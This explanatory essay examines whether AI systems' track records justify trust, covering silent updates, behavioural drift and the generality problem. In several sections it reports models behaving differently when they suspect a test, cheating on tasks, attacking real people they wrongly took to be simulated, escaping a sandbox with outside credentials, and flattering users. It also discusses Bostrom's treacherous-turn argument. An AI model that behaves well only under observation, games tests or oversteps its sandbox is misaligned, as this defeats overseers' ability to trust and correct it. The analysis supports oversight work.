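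Using several AI systems may not restore this independence. Zhang and colleagues found that the weather models they tested tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because developers had trained them on the same historical data. Language models also learn from overlapping collections of text.

Shared advice can also slow down later improvement. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, adapted a model of cultural evolution by Henrich. Each learner copies the most skilled person available. The most likely result is a skill that falls short of the teacher's by an amount α, and β measures how widely results vary around that point. Because results vary, the luckiest of many learners can surpass the teacher, and the next generation copies that person. With N learners, the best one ends up ahead of the teacher by an average of

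β(ln N + 0.58) − α

Zhong and colleagues assume that people who let AI do most of the work halve both α and β. The typical learner then immediately comes closer to the teacher, but the formula's expected gain per generation also halves. They assume that people who use AI only for suggestions reduce α by 20% and β by 5%. In simulations, populations that let AI do most of the work were ahead at first, but those that used it only for suggestions overtook them after 18 generations.

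Heavy use still spread within a mixed population because each person who switched to it did better than before. Lighter use could survive if people learned mainly from members of their own group, which allowed groups with better long-term results to spread their habits. The percentages are assumptions rather than measurements, and the model is about skill in tasks such as writing, not hidden dangers. But it shows how a practice can improve everyone's results for many generations while reducing the variation that later progress depends on.

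A shared system has a clear advantage because its provider can correct it for everyone at once. By contrast, villages in Congo have kept suffering from konzo long after people elsewhere knew how to prevent it. But the provider can only correct an error that someone has found. Such errors are easier to find if some offices keep processing applications without the system, because people can then compare the two sets of results.

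### Outcomes and approval

Part of an AI system's apparent record of good outcomes shows only that users were satisfied with its advice. Providers can collect ratings within seconds, but the results of following the advice may take months to appear, and providers may never learn of them.

Accuracy and user approval can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose system A is right in 90% of cases and tells users plainly when their plans are bad. Users approve of 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so its approval rate is 74%. System B is right in 80% of cases but is always encouraging. Users approve of 95% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones, so its approval rate is 94%. Collecting ratings from a million more users would make the estimates of these approval rates more precise, but B would still rank higher despite being less accurate.

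The danger is greater when developers use ratings to decide how a model should behave. This is also selection, but for approval, so Clarke and Heyes's warning about practices that are pleasant but harmful applies directly. OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model because it had led the model to flatter users (see "How much AI behaviour has changed between and within versions").

Ratings are better evidence when users give them after seeing the result. A programmer who has run the code knows whether it works, and a patient with acne can see whether her skin has improved. The official's colleagues rated last year's recommendations when the list came out, before any project had started. Asking them again when the projects end would take little effort and produce something much closer to a track record.

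### Bostrom's argument about good behaviour

A method of processing manioc removes the same amount of cyanide whether or not anyone is measuring, though cooks may follow it more carefully when a researcher visits. An AI system, by contrast, can respond to signs of a test, because those signs are part of the text it receives.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* why an AI system's good record could be misleading. Suppose a system has a goal that its developers would reject. While it is weak, they can correct it or shut it down if it misbehaves, and either would prevent it from achieving its goal. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to behave as well as a system with acceptable goals would. Once it is too powerful for anyone to stop, that reason disappears and its behaviour may change suddenly, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. He adds that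 if each more capable system has caused fewer accidents than the last, people may wrongly conclude in the meantime that greater capability makes AI safer.

The value of the record depends on how likely a badly motivated system would be to slip. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has such a hidden goal. If the system would behave perfectly with or without the goal, a million good outcomes leave the probability at 10%. If a system with the goal would have a one in 10,000 chance of giving itself away in each case, the probability falls to about 4% after 10,000 good outcomes and below 0.001% after 100,000.

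The argument is also most open to objection here. The system could behave perfectly only if it kept the same goal across many different tasks, understood what its developers would do, and never made a revealing mistake. Systems that are only beginning to acquire these abilities should make many such mistakes, which would warn people. Bostrom would reply that a warning helps only if people recognise it, and that they may treat early incidents as ordinary faults to fix. His argument shows that good behaviour under control is weak evidence about behaviour without control, even when the record of such behaviour is longer. He does not establish that any existing system has a hidden goal.

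### Do models notice tests, and does it matter?

Current models often consider whether they are being tested. In one test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of cases. The figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

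A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on that thought. In its own audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to measure how often the model did act on it, using tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, these readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about how large these effects were or whether they made the behaviour better or worse.

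A small experiment suggests that an AI system can behave very differently when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task whose scoring had an unintended flaw. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have taken the added sentence as a hint about what the testers wanted.

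Believing that a situation is a test can also make behaviour worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

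A good result is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the AISI investigation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. The improvement would be a reason to expect similar behaviour in ordinary use if it came from better training, but not if it came from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

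Testers can respond by making tests more like real work. AISI built a test environment that imitates a coding assistant at work inside an AI company. Models in this environment considered the possibility that they were being tested substantially less often than in the tool the environment was based on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release are necessary but that control should depend more on releasing systems in stages and monitoring them in use.

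One advantage of a track record from ordinary use over a test score is that the system can't tell which answers will be checked. Suppose a ministry uses an AI system to recommend which grant applications to approve. If an official picks 50 of last month's recommendations at random and has a specialist check them, nothing in those applications can have marked them as a test, because the official chose them only after the system had answered. Such checks can reveal how the system behaves in its present job, but not how it would behave if the ministry let it pay out the grants itself.

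## Which system a record belongs to

Suppose a specialist checks 50 of last month's grant recommendations and finds one mistake. The ministry now has an error rate of 2%, but the official cannot apply it to this month's recommendations until he has decided which system the rate describes. Reliabilism faces the same difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem.

### One answer, many kinds of process

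Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, introduce the problem with the example of Smith, who has good eyesight and knows the common trees. On a sunny afternoon she looks out of a window, sees a maple, and believes there is a maple near the house. She is clearly justified, and a reliabilist would say this is because the process that produced her belief is reliable. But that process was a particular sequence of light, nerve signals and brain events that happened only once, and a single event has no success rate.

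Only a type of process has a success rate, and the process that produced Smith's belief belongs to many types. She was forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She was also recognising a maple by its distinctive leaves, which is more reliable. Because she was looking through a pane of glass, she was also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable. Until reliabilists say which type counts, we cannot use their theory to determine whether Smith is justified.

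Conee and Feldman insist that the choice of type follow a general rule. They compare a theorist who picks the type case by case with someone who explains every horse race by saying that "the suitable type" of horse won, and works out what was suitable after seeing the result. Everyday categories are too broad to supply the rule. A quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak", and according to the summary on PhilArchive, philosophers still have not agreed that any proposed solution works.

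The official is reasoning from a success rate, and every success rate is calculated over some class of cases, so he faces the problem even if he rejects reliabilism. This morning's recommendation came from one run, which he could count in the record of the supplier, its current model family, the alias the ministry uses, the snapshot behind that alias, or the deployed system with today's instructions and settings.

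### The same history counted five ways

Suppose people have checked 60,000 answers across all the supplier's products over six years and found no failures, and that any failure would have shown at once. The official could draw five different records from these invented figures.

| Level | Checked answers, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 60,000 | 0.005% |
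| Model family | 12,000 | 0.025% |
| Alias | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Snapshot | 300 | 1% |
| Deployed system since Monday's change of instructions | 15 | 18% |

The 3,000 cases under the alias would be just enough for a decision in which the harm from a mistake is 999 times the benefit of a good answer. Even when the harm is only nine times the benefit, he needs 30 cases, and there have been only 15 since Monday.

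If the history includes failures, a seller can mislead by mixing the product's record with that of its current version. Suppose earlier snapshots under the alias made 30 errors in 2,700 cases, and the current one has made none in 300. The seller can truthfully say that the product has handled 3,000 cases and that the current version has never made an error. A careless buyer will remember 3,000 cases without an error. The buyer can judge by the product's record of 30 errors in 3,000 cases or the current version's record of none in 300, but neither establishes a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a thousand.

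A class can be too narrow to be useful. Nobody will submit this morning's application again in the same words, so a class limited to that wording would have an empty record. In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons proposes a rule meant to make classes narrow enough without making them that narrow. Under this rule, two acts of thinking belong to the same type if they follow the same step-by-step procedure with the same values of every variable that systematically affects how the procedure runs. Multiplying by looking up a table is a different procedure from multiplying by repeated addition. The relevant variables include attention and lighting but not the day of the week.

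Lyons writes about human minds. Applied to AI, his rule would put two answers in the same record if the same weights produced them under the same instructions, filters and other settings that affect answers. The record would then belong to roughly the deployed system. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) arrives at a similar unit by comparing AI systems with medical treatments. It assesses the reliability of the whole ensemble around a machine learning system, and separately the reliability of its use.

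This is the most sensible unit for the official too, but it has two drawbacks. It does not settle which applications are similar enough to count, since a system can be reliable for village halls and unreliable for research laboratories. Lyons deliberately sets aside the question of environments. The official must also know when a setting has changed.

The company's longer record still has some value, though it doesn't count as 60,000 cases. Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, points out that one event can complete several processes of different lengths. When a traveller reaches a friend's door in New York, his last step completes both a walk from the subway and a journey from Michigan. He may be good at finding his way around Manhattan but bad at getting to the airport on time. This morning's recommendation likewise completed both a short calculation and a years-long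 process in which the supplier trained, tested and replaced its models.

In that longer process, each release counts as one case, however many million answers it gave. If ten releases in a row have served customers well, the official has ten cases, and the 95% upper bound on the share of bad releases is 26%.

### What can change under one name

A silent update is a change to an AI system that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and date. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) stress that such a change need not involve the weights. An undisclosed change to a safety filter also counts, but the same change would not be silent if it had a dated entry in a public changelog. Several layers of a system can change in this way, and the examples below include both announced and unannounced changes.

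The most obvious layer is the *weights*. A provider can train a model further or replace it with a smaller one trained to imitate it. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the company began serving a retrained model under the name deepseek-v4-flash on 31 July. It had the same size and design as its predecessor, and customers received it without having to change anything.

A provider can also keep the weights but store them at lower *numerical precision*, which saves memory and computing time. Rounding the weights shifts the model's results slightly. If two next tokens were almost equally likely, the shift can reverse which is more likely, and the rest of the answer continues from a different token. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting service Together AI discloses that it runs gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format. Its competitor Groq runs the same weights without disclosing the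 precision.

*Instructions* are text that the provider adds before the user's question. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that several weeks of testing had revealed no problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation for two models, and the company withdrew the line after four days. Instructions can also change without the company's approval. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions for users of the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

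Filters can differ between services that offer the same model. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI models by default, but OpenAI's own service for developers does not. A customer who moves from OpenAI's service to Azure keeps the same model, but Azure may block requests that OpenAI's service answered.

*Routing* software sends each request to a server or model. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour (InfoQ, 2025). Two overlapping faults affected other models and hardware, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. Even a different graphics chip or compiler setting can alter a model's output, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026).

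*Retrieval* supplies a model with documents to read before it answers. Abraham and Bucknall include it among the layers that can change, but they describe no incident involving it. DeepSeek's own app combines its model with web search, file reading and safety checks, which the company opened to outside developers only in November 2026. Before then, a developer who tested the model alone was not testing what app users received. A search index also changes whenever the web does. If the official's system searches for news about applicants, its recommendations can change overnight even if its supplier changes nothing.

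The last layer is the *reasoning budget*, which limits how much intermediate text a model writes before it answers. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code from high to medium because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic had announced the lower setting inside the program, but most users kept the new default.

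None of these changes to Claude Code affected Anthropic's service for developers. Two customers using Opus 4.6 that March could therefore have been using systems that behaved differently, and neither could rely on the other's record.

Sometimes even the provider doesn't know how its system has changed. On 26 March Anthropic made a change meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the model kept losing access to its reasons for earlier actions. The change passed human and automated reviews, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

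Users know even less about which system they are using. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, gave 25 programming tasks to several Claude models through the ordinary website. On one database task, Sonnet 4's code passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change, but they ran each task only three to five times, so random variation could also explain the result. They add that a user who notices a real change cannot tell whether new weights, safety rules or servers caused it.

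### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall examined how much providers disclose about such changes. Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models, and whether published safety tests identify the model that customers receive. They applied it to nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosting services, which run other companies' models, on four separate questions.

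The nine companies averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. The individual answers are more informative than the totals.

| What the company provides | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| A name that it documents as staying with one snapshot | 5 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
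| The exact snapshot that it tested for safety | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the system they use is the one it tested | 0 |

Anthropic is the partial exception in the fifth row. It said it had tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of the dangerous-capability scores it reported are the highest from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards.

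Even when a model is well documented, its published test results can be hard to match to the version a customer uses. OpenAI's forty-page safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while OpenAI offers developers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report does not identify the snapshot that produced the results, so a customer cannot tell whether they apply to the one he uses. Even if the report named the snapshot, he would have to trust OpenAI that he was using it, because OpenAI supplies the model name returned with each answer.

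Chatbots are even harder to identify. Seven of the nine companies run one alongside their service for developers, and none discloses which snapshot it runs on at a given time. If the official tries a question in the supplier's chatbot at home, he may learn little about the system at his workplace.

Contracts can also limit testing. Six of the nine companies have terms that could restrict outsiders' comparisons of models. Cohere, which had the second-highest score, explicitly prohibits benchmarking. The other five forbid customers from using the service for competing products, a restriction that may not affect a ministry testing a tool it has bought.

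The scorecard has several weaknesses. One author did all the scoring, and the other checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how far two raters would have agreed. The paper gives both three and four as the number of companies that document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. The average depends on how many points each question carries. Meta's service was partly closed to outsiders during the study, which limited what the two researchers could verify.

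The finding that no company lets outsiders confirm what they are using is more reliable than the average score, because a single counterexample would refute it and Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation and archived web pages for one. But the scorecard measures only public disclosure, so a company with excellent internal records could score badly, and a low score does not show that a company has made any silent updates.

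Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, a hosting service, labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can later check that it is unchanged. "What must stay fixed for trust to accumulate" covers such arrangements and the rules Abraham and Bucknall propose for disclosing changes.

### Ten releases under one name

The clearest example in the study is deepseek-chat, a name DeepSeek used for ten documented releases in nineteen months. According to DeepSeek's log, the first came out on 17 May 2024 and the tenth on 1 December 2025. The nine releases that had been replaced by December 2025 each lasted 150 days or less, and the shortest lasted one week, in September 2025.

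Suppose a ministry had used deepseek-chat to recommend grants since the first of these releases, and that it takes two years to tell whether a grant was bad. When the first results arrived in May 2026, the name pointed to an eleventh model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the company planned to withdraw it in July. The ministry would have learned how good the 2024 model's recommendations were, but could no longer get that model's advice under the old name.

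DeepSeek announced and dated these releases, so a customer who kept the date of every answer could use the log to divide his record into ten parts. If he noted only the model's name, his record would combine answers from different releases, and he could not separate them.

More specific model names do not always identify a single system. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek retired its V4 Flash model and temporarily sent requests for deepseek-v4-flash to the newer V4.1 Flash. It recommended a new name, deepseek-flash, and switched that name to another version five weeks later.

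### Whether traditions have the same problem

Traditional practices also fall under several types at once. Tonight's manioc dish is the product of a few days of soaking and cooking, but also of the cook's childhood training and centuries of copying. People in the Americas have eaten bitter manioc for thousands of years, but that record covers many recipes, and her family's version may be only a few generations old. A defender of tradition can therefore mislead in the same way as the salesman, by citing the age of the whole practice in support of one household's variant.

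In Bandundu, the old record belonged to the longer soaking of manioc. Anyone who counted both methods as "soaked manioc" would have wrongly credited the shorter soaking with that record.

Traditions usually change more slowly than AI systems, although Bandundu's shortcuts also spread quickly. Ten generations of cooks span about 250 years, while deepseek-chat went through ten releases in less than two. The speed of change matters because a version may be replaced before its harms appear. Chronic poisoning has time to develop when a cook keeps the same method for 40 years, but a model that lasts 150 days can be replaced before anyone discovers its first bad grant.

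A change in a recipe is also easier to see. A cook knows how many nights she has soaked the roots, and her neighbours may know too. The city customers who bought Bandundu's manioc saw only the product, so their position was closer to the official's.

Outsiders can detect some changes to AI systems. Chauvin and colleagues sent tiny requests every hour to 189 model services from ten providers for over four months, and recorded the probabilities the services returned for the next token. These probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, because servers handle many requests together and may use different hardware. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compared averages before and after each point in time. They found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. Monitoring one service this way would cost about 14 US cents a year, but it works only if the service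 returns the probabilities. Of the services they could reach through one large gateway, 23% did. The method also can't show which layer changed or whether the answers got worse. "How much AI behaviour has changed between and within versions" covers measurements of the answers.

Old recipes often survive alongside new ones, as the longer soaking did in Bas-Zaire, but an old AI system may become unavailable to everyone. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, and Amazon's hosting service listed it for another 143 days. Once no service offers a model, customers can no longer ask it a new question and compare its answer with its successor's.

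An AI system could be preserved more faithfully than any tradition. No cook can prove that she soaks and grates exactly as her great-grandmother did, but a saved snapshot of a model's weights stays identical for as long as someone keeps it. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can keep a copy. But to repeat last year's recommendations, the official would also need last year's instructions, filters, settings and search results.

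## How much AI behaviour has changed between and within versions

Most people use AI systems that their providers keep changing. *Behavioural drift* is a measured change over time in how a system answers the same questions, beyond its ordinary random variation. Researchers have measured large changes between successive versions of AI models. They have also reported changes within versions that providers describe as fixed, though the evidence for these is weaker.

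### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published the best-known measurement of drift, which compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime or composite fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

Every number in that first test was prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored 0%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed this and tried composite numbers too. They found that the March version mostly answered "prime" and the June version mostly answered "composite", whatever the number was. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that it had not lost an ability, because neither version could tell prime numbers from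 composite ones.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and composites. GPT-4 scored 84% in March and 51% in June. A program that always gave the same answer would score 50%, about the same as the June version. The March version scored well above that, so it was probably doing more than guessing. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the June version being less responsive to instructions to work step by step.

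Such scores depend heavily on the mix of questions. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. A program that always answers "composite" would score 0% on primes alone, 50% on a set of half primes and half composites, and about 89% on numbers drawn at random from that range.

Results on the other tasks were mixed. GPT-3.5 became much better at recognising primes over the same three months, and GPT-4 improved at questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions and opinion surveys. Both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that many of GPT-4's June programs failed the test only because the model had put formatting marks around them.

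According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a model gets most of its abilities from a long and expensive first stage of training. Developers then shape its behaviour with cheaper training, which they can repeat often, so behaviour should change more often than ability. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change in behaviour can harm users as much as a lost ability, because people build their work around how a model behaves.

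When the official in the ministry tries to fix the problem, rewording his request may restore the old quality, but only if the system can still judge applications well. Until he finds a remedy, his error rate is the same whether or not the system has kept that ability. The track record consists of answers to the questions he actually asked, so it can become out of date even if the system's abilities are intact.

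The March and June versions were separate dated snapshots, and the alias gpt-4 switched from the March snapshot to the June one. A customer who requested the March snapshot by date could have kept using it for some time.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released a harmful update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to the company's 2 May account, the update went out on 24 and 25 April and combined several changes meant to make better use of newer data, users' feedback and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. One change added a reward signal (a score that training pushes a model to increase) based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

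Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

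By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could clearly see the problem from users' reactions and its own monitoring. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle.

OpenAI found this error quickly because users can see flattery in a single answer, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update had instead made GPT-4o slightly worse at choosing between grant applications, nobody could have seen that from a single answer, and people might not have noticed the first bad projects until two years later.

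### A reversal under one alias

OpenAI's account gives no figure for how much more the model flattered people. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured similar behaviour in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusions, starting from one of 14 openings, such as a theory about vaccines or the first signs of mania. The researchers tried each opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both on the ChatGPT website and through OpenAI's service for developers. Graders counted four kinds of good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help, and four kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They weighted each instance from 1 to 3 by strength.

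The conversations took place in early October 2025. A co-author had run the same 14 openings in mid-August, under the same model name in the developer service, gpt-5-chat-latest. An AI model graded both sets. In its scores, bad behaviour outweighed good by about ten to one in August, and good outweighed bad by a similar factor in October. Two human graders scored only the October conversations and found a smaller margin, averaging 5.05 per reply for good behaviour and 1.95 for bad.

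The comparison involves only 14 conversations at each date, and the August tests belonged to a separate project, so differences in method might explain some of the change. But GPT-4o, tested as chatgpt-4o-latest, scored about the same at both dates, and a difference in method should have affected its scores too.

OpenAI describes gpt-5-chat-latest as an alias for whatever snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so the model behind that name can change. On 3 October it announced an update meant to improve GPT-5's replies to people in distress. This may explain the reversal, if the update had reached the developer service by the time of the tests. The change was probably an improvement, but a charity that had rejected the model in August for encouraging delusions would have been relying on an outdated result two months later.

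Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that such changes make nearly all safety testing pointless, because one of the two model names they tested at both dates gave stable results. Judging by their figures, where people use a model can matter as much as when they use it. In October, GPT-4o's score for bad behaviour was 12.70 per reply through the developer service and 7.40 on the website, where it also suggested outside help about 40 times as often.

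### Changes under fixed names

An alias is meant to point to different model versions over time. Changes in behaviour under a name that the provider describes as fixed would be more worrying, because careful customers choose such names to avoid change. Two researchers reported such changes in 2026.

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, studied what happens when one AI system learns from another's verdicts. An AI agent chose among 11 styles of answering, such as working step by step, and GPT-4o compared each answer with a standard one. The agent became more likely to reuse a style if its answer won and less likely if it lost. Liu trained some agents on text tasks and then on tasks about pictures, and others on the picture tasks alone. Liu then measured how far the earlier text training had shifted an agent's final preferences,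 with zero meaning no difference.

In May 2026 the effect averaged 1.176 over eight runs, ranging from 0.74 to 1.74. In June Liu repeated the experiment with the same dated snapshot name, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and the effect was zero in all eight runs. Liu considers an unannounced update the only plausible explanation.

A technical fault is at least as plausible an explanation for the zeros as an update. Both sets of runs reached GPT-4o through an intermediary called api2d. On 27 June Liu reran the experiment with the same snapshot name through a different service, and the effect returned to about 1. If an update had caused the zeros, OpenAI would have had to change a dated snapshot and then change it back within weeks.

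The exact zeros are also suspicious. The agents chose styles partly at random, so their results should have differed slightly even if GPT-4o had no preferences. Identical results suggest that the agents' preferences never changed, as would happen if they received no usable verdicts. In another part of the study, Liu excluded GPT-4o runs that showed no preferences and zero accuracy as a data error.

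This is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI altered the snapshot. But a customer of the intermediary would still have received different results under an unchanged name, with no obvious way to tell a fault from an update. The case also shows how a faulty checker can mislead. If the ministry used one AI model to grade another's recommendations, a change in the grader would look like a change in the system it was grading.

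The other case involves Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's fixed snapshots. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models on 20 moral dilemmas, asking each question in many forms. If a consistent model answers "yes" when asked whether it approves of an action, it should answer "no" when asked whether it opposes it. Huang measured how far the models departed from this pattern and how much the printed order of the answers influenced them. Both measures range from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias.

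Huang compared Sonnet 4.6's answers to the same questions in June and August 2026. With reasoning switched off, the effect of printed order fell by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the bias towards answering "no" to both questions stayed at −0.273. With reasoning set to low, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of cases in June and in none in August. It also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary treatment.

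The estimate for printed order is based on only 11 matched groups of questions, so chance could explain some of the fall. However, two larger comparisons found falls of 41% to 48%. Chance must also have affected the other score, since even an unchanged model that answers partly at random would rarely reproduce a result to three decimal places.

The program Huang used to send the questions added a short text to each one. Only the date and version number in that text changed, and the model could see both. A change in the software around the weights is a more likely cause. A new safety classifier, for example, could explain the refusals. Huang does not claim to know the cause. A model that stops reasoning before it answers has changed considerably, though Anthropic describes the differences that result from such software changes as minor.

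If Huang had combined all the measures into one score, the unchanged bias would have partly masked the change in the effect of printed order. Similarly, if the official tracked only his system's overall error rate, that rate could stay the same while the system became better at judging village halls and worse at judging research laboratories.

### How much successive versions differ

Differences between named versions are easier to establish than changes within a version, because nobody disputes that something changed. Anthropic tested several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the later Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November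 2026).

The rate for Mythos 5.2 was about a twelfth of the rate for a model whose name differs by only two characters. Claude Opus 5.5, which belongs to a different line of Anthropic models, had a rate of 3.3%, almost the same as Mythos 5.2. Similar names are therefore a poor guide to similar behaviour. Some of the improvement may reflect awareness of being tested, since outputs from Mythos 5.2 mentioned a suspected test more often than those from other recent Claude models.

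A new version can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on Huang's measure of yes–no bias. This means it answered "no" about 95% of the time, whether it was asked if it approved or if it opposed. Sonnet 4.6 scored −0.27, and Sonnet 5 scored 0.07, which is close to no bias.

Huang also measured whether models favoured affirmative verdicts when the answers were the neutral labels A and B. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.04, which was indistinguishable from zero, but Sonnet 5 scored 0.26. A buyer who looked only at the yes–no questions would have concluded that the bias was gone.

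Such scores can depend heavily on the wording of the questions. For another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the preference for affirmative verdicts fell from 0.42 to 0.13 when Huang replaced "Do you oppose this?" with a fully rewritten question. A comparison between two dates or versions therefore has to use exactly the same wording.

### Telling drift from noise

A setting called temperature partly determines how much a system's answers vary by chance. At a temperature of zero, the software should always pick the most probable next token, so the answer should never vary.

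Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical requests to two small models, up to 30 times each. At temperature zero, the number of different answers was about 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for a version of Llama run on Nicholson's own hardware, or about seven and three different answers in 30 runs. Small changes in a request's wording raised the figures to 57% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every answer was different.

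Nicholson counted any change of wording as a different answer, so these figures overstate how often the meaning changed. Even so, getting two different answers to a question asked once in May and once in June is almost no evidence of drift.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, proposes testing a measure of drift the way a laboratory tests a scale. The lab weighs the same object twice, then weighs objects of known mass, and states the smallest difference the scale can detect. Kaplan did the equivalent with two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

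The main test had 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether a model would take more resources, access or influence than its task required. A separate AI model classified the answers as acceptable or not.

As a null test, each model first answered every question twice. Since nothing had changed, any difference between the two rounds was noise. Across 40 comparisons, the differences averaged 0.6 percentage points, though individual differences were typically about 3 points in either direction. Two of the 40 looked statistically significant, as expected by chance at the usual 5% level.

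Kaplan next trained copies of the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that contained subtly harmful advice. A sound instrument should show little change after training on correct advice and a larger change as the harmful share rises. Kaplan compared each copy with one trained only on correct advice, because any extra training can change a model somewhat.

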